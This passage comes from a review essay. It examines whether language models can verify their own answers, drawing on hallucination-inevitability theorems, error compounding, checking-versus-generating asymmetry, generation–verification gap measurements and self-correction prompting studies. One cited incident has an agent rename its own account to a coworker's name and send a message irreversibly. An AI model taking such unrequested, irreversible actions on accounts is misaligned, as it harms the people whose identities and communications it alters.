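The argument starts from the amount of computation that attention requires. For an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, a model performs roughly N²·d operations, whatever the task. A small Llama model always ran 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt was a question about renewable energy or a puzzle about numbers. According to Theorem 1, a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N. According to a corollary,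 one agent cannot in general check another's work, because many checks also need more than N²·d operations.

N²·d is the amount of computation in only one pass, and a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. The Llama figure is about 6.4 billion operations per token, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning would add at least 64 trillion operations. The paper's first example is a request to list every string of k tokens, which takes exponential time. But the list is exponentially long, so a model that writes it out also makes exponentially many passes.

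The theorem has a problem even for a single pass. If n is smaller than N, then n³ is smaller than N²·n, which is no more than N²·d as long as n doesn't exceed d. Since d is in the thousands for large models, a cubic task of moderate size fits within the N²·d operations of one pass. Matrix multiplication, the paper's second example, always fits if the prompt contains the matrices. Two n-by-n matrices have 2n² entries, so N is at least 2n², and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. The operation count therefore gives no reason why a model can't multiply the matrices correctly, though it doesn't show that a model will.

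Their main example of verification is the travelling salesperson problem, where the checker must confirm that a route through a set of cities is the shortest possible. They assume that it must compare the route with all the others, about 10¹⁷ of them for 20 cities. Michael Held and Richard Karp's method from the 1960s needs only about n²·2ⁿ steps, or 420 million for 20 cities. The Llama model ran far more operations than that on its 17 tokens, though a model can't use its operations to run just any algorithm. As the number of cities grows, confirming that a route is the shortest becomes infeasible for language models and for every other known computer program, including any external checker.

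Sikka and Sikka gave two reasons for doubting that reasoning models avoid the limit. The first is that each reasoning step can still do only the same limited amount of computation, but Merrill and Sabharwal's proof shows that many such steps can add up to a long computation. The second is that models are allowed too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks. This is a fair practical point, but it isn't a fixed limit, because the allowance differs between systems and developers can raise it.

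They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without properly carrying out the computation, so their theorem doesn't directly concern how often answers or verdicts are wrong. They accept that several models working together, or a model combined with more rigorous tools, can do more than one model alone.

### A truth chosen to defeat the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use the same trick as the halting proof. They treat a language model as any program that returns an answer to every input, and the truth as a function f that gives the one correct answer to each. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with f somewhere. They then list all the models under consideration, list all the questions, and define f so that it differs from model 0 on question 0, from model 1 on question 1, and so on.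 With three invented models and yes-or-no questions, it looks like this:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | *yes* | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | *yes* | no |
| Model 2 | no | no | *no* |
| The "truth" f | no | no | yes |

Every model in the list is wrong at least once, and a variation on the construction makes each one wrong infinitely often. A single model counts as a list of one, so for any model, whatever its architecture or training, there is a ground truth that it gets wrong. It follows that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating (their Corollary 1). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points out that adding a second model to correct the first doesn't help, because the theorem covers the second model too.

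The proof is valid, but it relies on an opponent who sees the models and then chooses which answers are true. When a model checks sums, the rules of arithmetic already fix the answers, and a simple program can correctly compute every sum that fits in memory. The theorem rules out a single model that is right in every possible world, but it leaves open whether a model can be right about arithmetic, contract law or the contents of a file.

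Xu and colleagues do name some real problems that current models fail to solve, such as listing all strings of length n from a two-letter alphabet. As in the previous argument, these are hard for any program because the time they need grows exponentially.

The theorem covers a model that reasons at length, since the whole process is still one program. It doesn't cover a model with tools or databases that supply information about f beyond the training examples, and Xu and colleagues call it "inapplicable" there. They also allow a model to refuse as many questions as it likes, so a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering. If it answers any question outside its training data, it will be wrong in some possible world.

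Being wrong on infinitely many questions may also matter very little. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but disputes its practical importance, because however people choose what to ask, some finite set of questions accounts for 99.9999% of what they ask. A model could answer every question in that set correctly and still be wrong on the infinitely many others.

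*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies error rates directly, using a game in which an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce further strings that belong to it. It proves that the algorithm can handle some collections of languages only if it is allowed a higher error rate, and that for others an opponent can keep it from ever producing a correct string. So the achievable error rate depends on what there is to learn, which the claim that errors are inevitable leaves out.

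### Errors that come from fitting the data

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala made a statistical argument about facts with no pattern behind them, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been through pretraining (the first stage, in which it learns to predict text) should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

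The reasoning goes back to a method of Turing's for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many facts appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all. A model whose probabilities match the data has to assign some probability to statements it hasn't seen, but it can't tell which of them are true. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, for example, so most of that probability goes to wrong dates.

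Their model of the problem is narrow. It has no prompts and, as *Innovation* (2026) notes, no ordinary notion of truth. It treats as a "fact" anything that the source of the training documents might contain, so a language model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to prompts and to the answer "I don't know", and connected it to checking. They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid strings from the training distribution and half are wrong strings picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test if one counts a string as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong strings. They prove that

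error rate in generating ≥ 2 × (error rate on Is-It-Valid) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid strings and δ measures miscalibration, the difference between how much probability the model and the training data give to the strings above the threshold.

The proof treats the test's two kinds of error separately. If the test wrongly accepts some wrong strings, the model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it must generate them at least as often as they appear among the wrong items of the test. If the test wrongly rejects some valid strings, those strings are below the threshold. The training data gives some share of its probability to strings below the threshold, and the model gives them the same share, within δ. Little of that share can go to valid strings, since there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to wrong strings. Adding the two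 parts gives the bound, and the factor of 2 appears because each part concerns only half of the test.

If a model misclassifies 10% of the items and the last two terms are negligible, then at least 20% of what it generates is wrong. The inequality also implies that a calibrated model that rarely generates errors must be good at telling valid strings from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues describe generating valid text as in some sense harder than judging it. The test uses only the probability the model assigns to the string, so the result doesn't limit how accurately the same model might judge the string by working through the problem.

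The error rate on Is-It-Valid can also change. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word letter by letter and counted one. But no amount of reasoning will produce a birthday that never appeared in the training data.

Kalai and colleagues themselves say that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining alone. A system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong. It would violate the theorem's assumption that δ is small, but developers don't have to keep δ small after pretraining.

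### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing when they could abstain because of how developers score them. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On those tests, any guess has a better expected score than abstaining.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to take away t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. A model that is right with probability p can expect

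p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

points if it answers, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a mistake costs 9 points. Answering with 80% confidence then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, while answering with 95% confidence has one of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. (For t = 0.75 the formula gives a penalty of 3, though the paper prints 2.)

Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions, all correctly, and abstains on the rest. A second model gives the same 60 answers and guesses on the other 40, getting 10 of them right. Under ordinary scoring, the second model scores 70 and the first scores 60. With t = 0.9, each wrong answer loses 9 points, so the second model scores 70 − 30 × 9 = −200, while the first still scores 60.

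This part of the paper supports the engineering view because it attributes many confident errors to an incentive that people can change. But the rule only rewards a model for acting on its confidence, so a model that is 95% sure of its wrong answers will keep giving them. Experiments are needed to find out whether models can tell when they are likely to be wrong.

### Errors that accumulate

Yann LeCun, of New York University and at the time also of Meta, made the most quoted argument of this kind. In LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, he let e be the probability that any given token takes the model outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

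P(correct) = (1−e)ⁿ

and he concluded that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The version quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* adds that the formula assumes independent errors.

The arithmetic is right. With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of completing 69 steps without an error is just under half, and for 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%. According to *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026), the formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that no error is ever repaired.

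The last of these assumptions no longer holds when a system has a working check. If the system checks every step and redoes it until the check passes, the check multiplies the odds that an accepted step is right by the same factor as in the example of the hundred answers.

The next table applies this to the same checkers, with e at 1%. The MATH-500 and AceMath rates are for whole answers, not single steps, so the results are only an illustration.

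| Checker | Wrong steps passed | Errors per accepted step | Chance that 1,000 steps are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0.004% |
| Lenient (invented) | 80% | 0.84% | 0.02% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 0.40% | 1.8% |
| Strict (invented) | 20% | 0.21% | 12% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 0.033% | 72% |
| Sound | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An imperfect check of this kind slows the decay but doesn't stop it, so LeCun's worry still applies to very long tasks. The calculation is also optimistic because it treats retries as independent, when a checker with the same blind spot as the model will pass the same mistake every time.

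A system is more reliable if it can also repair old errors. Miranda suggests modelling this as a process that moves between being on track and being off track. If a system goes off track with probability 0.01 per step and gets back with probability 0.2, then in the long run it is on track 0.2/0.21, or 95%, of the time, however many steps it takes. The possibility of repair also shows that LeCun's definition of e is ambiguous. A wrong token doesn't necessarily take the model outside the set of correct answers, because a text that contains a mistake followed by its correction can still end in the right answer. Miranda proposed testing which model fits real systems better but reported no results.

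The other two assumptions are doubtful as well. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the others become easier to predict as the text gets longer. If only 50 to 100 tokens out of 1,000 can go wrong, each with a 1% chance of error, the chance of success is 37–61%. But errors that aren't independent can also make success less likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models make more mistakes when their context already contains their own mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, though letting models reason before answering reduced it.

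*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gives a direct counterexample to the claim that long outputs are bound to fail. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Sikka and Sikka had cited the collapse of reasoning models on this puzzle as evidence for their limit. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. The system sampled several answers for each move, chose among them by vote, and made no errors. If its error rate had been one in a million per move, it would have had only a 35% chance of finishing without an error. It had no sound checker. Voting works here because each move is simple and most samples get it right, but it would fail wherever most samples make the same mistake.

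Ordinary agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) are much worse at recovering from errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovered from 18.74% of its erroneous steps on two tests of tool use and fully corrected 14.19% of the runs that contained errors. *LEAD* (2026) finds that accuracy falls quickly over long puzzles even when each step is easy, and that splitting up the task is necessary for stability.

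Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, so the information needed for a check was usually available. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the evidence. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover.

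Some errors also can't be undone once they are noticed. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Returning the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account name or unsent the message, so the check has to happen before actions like these.

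### What each argument covers

| Argument | What it rules out | Does it cover long reasoning? | Does it cover tools? | Does it cover abstention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting problem and Rice's theorem | A program that always gives the right yes-or-no verdict on every program | Yes | Yes, if the tools are programs | No; a checker that may return "don't know" can be sound |
| Gödel's second theorem | A consistent theory's proof of its own consistency | It does not concern checks of single outputs | As for reasoning | As for reasoning |
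| Limits on one pass | Correct immediate verdicts on some problems at every size, if standard conjectures hold | No | No | No |
| Cost of one pass | Completing a computation with fewer operations than it needs | Only if the token budget is too small | No | Not considered |
| Diagonal argument | One model that agrees with every possible truth | Yes | No, if they supply outside information about the truth | Only if the model answers some unseen question |
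| Facts seen once | Low error on patternless facts in a calibrated base model | No | No | No |
| Is-It-Valid bound | Low error in a calibrated model that cannot tell valid strings from invalid ones | Only if the model stays calibrated in the theorem's sense | As for reasoning | Yes, but a model can avoid errors by abstaining if it gives up that calibration |
| Accumulating errors | Long correct outputs when errors are independent and permanent | Not if the reasoning repairs errors | Not if a tool catches errors in time | Not considered |

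## Is checking easier than producing?

Many people expect language models to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because complexity theory has many examples of problems whose answers take far less work to check than to find. If they are, a model that usually fails to solve a problem might still recognise a right answer among its attempts.

### Certificates and random tests

Suppose a school must fit 50 exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. There are 3⁵⁰ ways to assign the slots, or about 7 × 10²³. Good algorithms avoid trying most of them, but the worst-case time of every known algorithm still grows exponentially with the number of exams. A finished timetable is easy to check, because 50 exams form only 1,225 pairs, and the checker confirms that no two exams that share a student are in the same slot.

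The finished timetable is a certificate, a piece of evidence that lets someone confirm an answer quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has such a certificate. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly.

Checking is often easier than producing for only one of the two answers, yes or no. If the school has no workable timetable, nobody knows of a short proof that would always show this. Similarly, in the travelling salesperson problem, one shorter route disproves the claim that a given route is the shortest, but confirming that claim is very hard.

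Some answers take less computation to check than to produce, even without a certificate. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B by the school method takes n³ multiplications. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product C with about 3n² multiplications. The checker picks a vector r whose entries are randomly 0 or 1, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with r multiplied by C. If C is the product, the two results always agree.

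For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If someone claims that the last entry is 51, the four possible vectors give:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

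A wrong product never passes more than half the time. It has at least one wrong entry, say in column j. Whatever the rest of r looks like, switching the jth entry of r from 0 to 1 shifts the difference between the two results by the size of that error, so at most one of the two settings can hide it. Repeating the test 20 times with fresh random vectors cuts the chance of a false pass to at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 1,000 rows, those 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the school method. (Whoever produces C must not know the vectors in advance, or they could design an error that the test misses.)

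### Programs and models that prove their answers

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, gave a general definition of such checks. Testing a program shows that it works on the inputs tried, and proving it correct for all inputs is usually very hard. Their checker checks only one output, though it may run the program on other inputs to do so. If the program is right on every input, the checker must accept the output with high probability. If the output is wrong, the checker must reject it with high probability. Not counting the time spent running the program, the checker must also be much faster than the program, so that it can't just solve the problem again.

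One of their examples is testing whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their nodes. Suppose a program answers that networks G and H are different. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of them, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the shuffled network matches G. If G and H do differ, the program can always say yes when the checker picked G and no when it picked H. If they are the same, the program can't tell which one was picked, so its answer fits the pick only half the time. Again, 20 rounds bring the chance of a false pass below one in a million. Nearly all the checker's evidence comes from the program it is testing, but the checker never has to assume that the program's answers are right.

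A language model could also supply evidence for its answers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to output an answer and then prove to a verification program that the answer is right. A person writes this program for one task and proves that it is sound, and the user runs it. A sound program rejects wrong answers with high probability whatever the model does, even if the model has unlimited computing power and access to the program's code. The model's success is measured only on average, as the share of typical inputs for which the program accepts its answer.

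They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For 252 and 105, the model should output 21, followed by −2 and 5. The verifier confirms that 21 divides both inputs and that −2 × 252 + 5 × 105 = 21. Any number that divides both 252 and 105 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. A model that answered 7 could not prove it, because every sum of integer multiples of 252 and 105 is a multiple of 21.

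Their model was a small Transformer with 6.3 million parameters, working on numbers up to 10,000:

| Training | Answers that were right | Answers that the model proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Answers with accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and the intermediate steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

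For these models, proving an answer was harder than finding it. In the second row, the verifier rejected 39.7% of outputs, but only 1.2% had a wrong answer, so about 97% of the rejections were of correct answers with bad proofs. The intermediate steps helped a lot, and the models didn't merely copy them. However many steps Amit and colleagues showed in training, the models also proved answers for pairs that needed more.

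This gives a user a reason to trust a particular answer, which an average accuracy of 99% can't do. But an external checker judges the answer, not the model, and each new task needs its own checker and, with present methods, its own trained model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much of the work on verifying model outputs assumes the checker is correct. That assumption is safe when the checker is a few lines of arithmetic, but poor when it is a tired person or another language model.

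### The retrieval objection

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt that the classical asymmetry between producing and checking helps a model judge its own answers. Like Kambhampati and colleagues, they argue that a model retrieves its verdicts as it retrieves its solutions, so the amount of computation a task needs should hardly matter. On this view, a model does well where it was trained on plenty of similar text, and people probably publish far more solutions than careful rejections of wrong ones. Colouring the nodes of a network so that no linked pair matches is the same problem as the exam timetable. A program can check a colouring with a short loop, but GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings.

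*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* suggests detecting retrieval by renaming the objects and actions in a planning problem, so that the logic stays the same but the wording is unfamiliar. GPT-4 solved 40% of block-planning problems with the ordinary names and 4% with obscure ones. This is good evidence that GPT-4 depended on familiar wording, but weaker evidence that it was computing nothing, because people also do worse at a puzzle when its terms are misleading.

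The objection also applies only if the model retrieves its verdict, and a model with a chain of thought can work it out instead. It can write out the clashing pairs of exams one at a time and compare their slots, which takes at most 1,225 short lines. Finding a timetable by trial and error could take vastly more text, so the classical asymmetry between checking and producing still holds for such a model when measured in tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof shows that a Transformer can in principle follow such a step-by-step procedure, though trained models may skip steps or make them up.

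Another reply is to test models on open mathematical problems, which have no complete solution to retrieve. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 such problems for *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. The problems are associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and were open in August 2026. Five AI models were given a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four models solved none.

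New proofs may often combine existing techniques, as Adamczewski and Bloom themselves point out, so a defender of the retrieval view can still call them retrieval. But this reply gives up most of the original objection. If "retrieval" includes assembling known methods into a proof that nobody had found, it could also include assembling them into a check, and then the number of steps in the check matters again. The benchmark doesn't show that models do this when judging their own work, since a separate program checked the proofs.

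### Tasks without a shortcut

Even a model that can take advantage of checking being easier than producing will often face problems where it isn't easier. Adamczewski and Bloom write that "the vast majority of open problems have no generator–verifier gap", meaning that most call for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can test.

The Jacobian conjecture, about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, was an exception. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample found with the model Claude Fable 5. The counterexample consists of explicit polynomials, and one can check it by expanding a determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output. If the conjecture had been true, the solution would have been a proof, and experts can take months to check a long proof.

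Checking is again easier than producing when the proof is written in a formal language. Adamczewski and Bloom accept only proofs written in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. But this moves some of the work to the producer. A model may find a correct argument and still fail to formalise it, particularly if the argument relies on standard results that nobody has yet added to Lean's library. People also have to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

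Two earlier benchmarks included only problems whose solutions a program can test, but both still had difficulties. One of them, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, needed a handwritten verifier for each problem. In July 2026 its developers removed two problems because the verifiers weren't good enough at recognising correct solutions. They also estimated that 10–40% of the problems had no solution of the required form, which a program that tests proposed solutions can't show.

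Outside mathematics, checking an answer may be no easier than producing it, and may even be harder. Checking who won an election in 1911 requires knowing the winner or looking it up, and so does answering the question correctly. Anyone can write "no earlier paper reports this result" in a few seconds, but checking it could take weeks.

### The generation–verification gap

Whether real models benefit from the asymmetry is a question for measurement. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation–verification gap as

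gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that answers and g is the model that checks. J(f) is the average accuracy of f's answers, and û_g is the score g gives each answer. The function w turns scores into weights, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and f[w(û_g)] stands for f's answers after this weighting. In a self-check, f and g are the same model.

In their example, the question is how much a babysitter on $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes. Three of five sampled answers give the right figure, $10, so the accuracy before checking is 60%. The checker passes two of the right answers but rejects the third for an error that isn't there. It also passes a wrong answer of $8 that includes an invented $2 bonus. Two of the three answers that passed are right, which is 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 points.

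A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible on that question. In the babysitting example, the relative gap is 6.7 out of 40, or about 17%.

They sampled 128 answers to each question from models that had only been pretrained. The next table gives the gap, in percentage points, for four sizes of Qwen-2 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The checker wrote out its reasons, then scored each answer from 1 to 10. Self-checks are in italics, and B stands for billions of parameters.

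| Model that answered | 0.5B checks | 1.5B checks | 7B checks | 72B checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | *0.6* | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | *2.8* | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | *2.0* | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | *2.3* |

The gap grows from left to right in every row, so larger models were clearly better checkers. But their own mistakes were also harder to detect, so the gap shrinks down most of the columns. When models check their own work, these two effects largely cancel out. Across several model families, the absolute gap showed no steady trend with size, but the relative gap rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. Larger models therefore removed a larger share of their remaining errors, but they had fewer errors to remove, so the improvement in accuracy looked no bigger.

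The smallest models mostly gained nothing. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* reports a similar result for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 51 competition problems that it had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each. The researchers chose in advance which signs would indicate that the model judged reasoning better than it produced it, and they found none of them. However, problems so far beyond a model are a harsh test.

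How the model checks also matters. Song and colleagues found that some medium-sized models gained nothing when they had to give an immediate verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect", but models of this size and larger always gained when they wrote out their reasons. This counts against at least the version of the retrieval objection in which extra computation makes no difference.

The results by task are harder to interpret. On trivia questions, every size of Qwen-2 had a gap below one point, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. One would expect this if checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, the three smaller models gained nothing from filtering their own answers, but the 72B model rose from 8.8% to 25.8%, a much larger gain than on the word problems.

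The smaller models improved on word problems but not on Sudoku, which should be the clearest case of checking being easier than producing. Song and colleagues suspect that the training text included many checks of arithmetic but few of Sudoku grids. Familiarity may therefore matter more than complexity for small models, as Stechly and colleagues would predict. The 72B model's large gain on Sudoku suggests the opposite. Complexity theory is only a rough guide here, because its results about Sudoku concern grids that grow without limit, while the puzzles in this test were four-by-four, a size with only 288 completed grids.

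### Picking the best of eight

*The Self-Verification Cliff*, a 2026 workshop paper by Jain, compares the answer a model chooses with the best answer it produced. Jain sampled eight answers from each of two models to 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. GPT-5.4-mini's coverage, the share of problems on which at least one of its eight answers was right, was 54.7% (47 problems). When the model chose among its own answers, it got 41.9% right (36 problems).

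Jain reports that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of its headroom, which is the difference between coverage and the accuracy of a single answer. This implies that a single answer was right about 35% of the time. Self-checking therefore added about 7 points, which is the kind of gain that Song and colleagues measure, and still fell 13 points short of the best answer available. Song's gap measures how far a model's choice rises above unfiltered output, and Jain's measures how far it falls below the best sample. Both can grow at once, as in this invented example:

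| Model | Single answer | Own choice | Coverage of eight | Gain (Song) | Shortfall (Jain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30% | 35% | 45% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Stronger | 40% | 50% | 70% | 10 points | 20 points |

The stronger model gains twice as much from checking as the weaker one, but it also had twice as much to gain. Both models achieve a third of their possible improvement, so on that measure they check equally well.

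Jain concludes that the shortfall "widens with capability" because the stronger of the two models had the larger one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, since one was bound to have the larger shortfall. They also come from different companies, so they differ in training as well as ability. The samples are small too. GPT-5.4-mini recovered about 6 of its 17 problems of headroom, and one more would have raised its share from 36% to about 42%, almost the same as the 43% Jain reports for Gemini-3.5-flash, the other model. Jain also found that a stronger outside checker improved selection by 3.5 points and a weaker one reduced it by 2.3 points, but these differences amount to three problems and two problems, respectively.

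There is stronger evidence that models often fail to pick out a right answer they have already produced. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* found that several models weren't reliably better at choosing among their answers than at producing one. Jain goes further and calls the shortfall "a structural ceiling on same-model self-improvement", which would support the view that the limit is fixed.

But the ceiling may depend on how the model chooses among its answers. In *V1* (2026), a model compares its answers two at a time in a tournament, with extra comparisons for the pairs it is least sure about. This came close to full coverage and improved accuracy by up to 10% over scoring each answer separately. The tests used different models and some different problems, so they don't overturn Jain's figures, but they suggest that 36% may not be a fixed property of self-checking.

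### When a second look adds little

Lu and colleagues seem to contradict Song and colleagues. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that the strongest model families gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers as correct. Training for reasoning made self-checking worse. It improved Qwen3's accuracy at solving problems by 35.4% on average, but Qwen3 then missed more of its own mistakes and gained less from checking its answers. The same training made Qwen3 much better at checking answers from other model families.

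Part of the explanation is that the studies tested different models. Song and colleagues used older models without further training, and older model families also gained more from self-checks in Lu's results. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models already check their work before answering, so the easy mistakes are gone and a separate check finds little. If so, a small gap is a poor measure of a model's ability to check itself, because its accuracy already includes the benefit of that checking.

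This fits the engineering view, but the evidence is indirect. The model families that check themselves unprompted also differ from the others in age, training and overall ability, any of which could reduce the gain from a separate check. A better test would be to stop a reasoning model from checking as it works, then measure whether its accuracy falls and whether a separate check helps more.

The mistakes that remain may be hard for any checker to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking each step of difficult mathematical solutions, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at spotting errors in its own solutions than in those of other models. GPT-5 also had more trouble with Gemini's errors than with those of any other model, including itself, so at least part of Gemini's difficulty came from the errors themselves rather than from blindness to its own mistakes.

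Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more with mathematics, logic puzzles and Sudoku than with questions of factual knowledge. This agrees with Song's results on trivia, though the gains from self-checks were small on all tasks. Chen and colleagues improved checking through training, so measurements on untrained checkers do not set an upper limit on how well models can check.

Matrix multiplication was among the nine tasks in Lu et al., who write that verifying a product "offers no such shortcut", unlike verifying a Sudoku solution. Freivalds's test is a shortcut, although it saves far less work than the one for Sudoku and would save little for small matrices. A language model that doesn't use the test, and instead checks a product by multiplying the matrices again, does as much work as before and has as many chances to make a mistake.

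## Prompting experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2023 several research groups reported that a language model could improve its answers without further training when prompted to criticise them and try again. In Self-Refine, by Aman Madaan and colleagues, a model writes feedback on its own output and then revises it. In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, a model reflects in writing on a failed attempt before making the next one. Yixuan Weng and colleagues compared self-verification to the way people recheck their own reasoning. Some of the claims were very broad. Stechly and colleagues quote the Reflexion paper's phrase "emergent property of self-reflection" and the Self-Refine paper's claim that a model can often give itself useful feedback even when its first try falls short.

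Later experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contradicted most of this for tasks with definite right answers. But they tested particular prompts as well as particular models, so it's hard to tell whether the failures came from the prompts or the models.

### With and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues used a three-step prompt in which a model answers, looks for problems with its answer and then answers again. They tested it with and without oracle labels, allowing up to two rounds of review. Without labels, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

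The experiments used school word problems from GSM8K, multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA, and HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. The models answered the HotpotQA questions from memory. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | With labels | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
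| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Labels can only raise the score, because they prevent the model from revising right answers. They also make multiple-choice questions much easier. Stechly and colleagues point out that anyone given enough verdicts can solve such a question by never repeating a rejected option. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so when the first choice is wrong, guessing at random among the other four and then the remaining three would find the right answer half the time. This would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, nearly as high as GPT-3.5 scored by reflecting on its answers. It would raise GPT-4's score from 82.0% to 91.0%, higher than GPT-4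 scored by reflecting.

No score rose when the models reviewed their answers without labels. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by half after one review. Huang and colleagues think this is because the wrong options are usually somewhat relevant to the question, so a request to find problems pushes the model towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer about three-quarters of the time, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. GPT-4's results come from small samples of 200 questions each for GSM8K and CommonSenseQA and 100 for HotpotQA. On GSM8K, GPT-4 had 191 right answers at first, 183 after one review and 178 after two.

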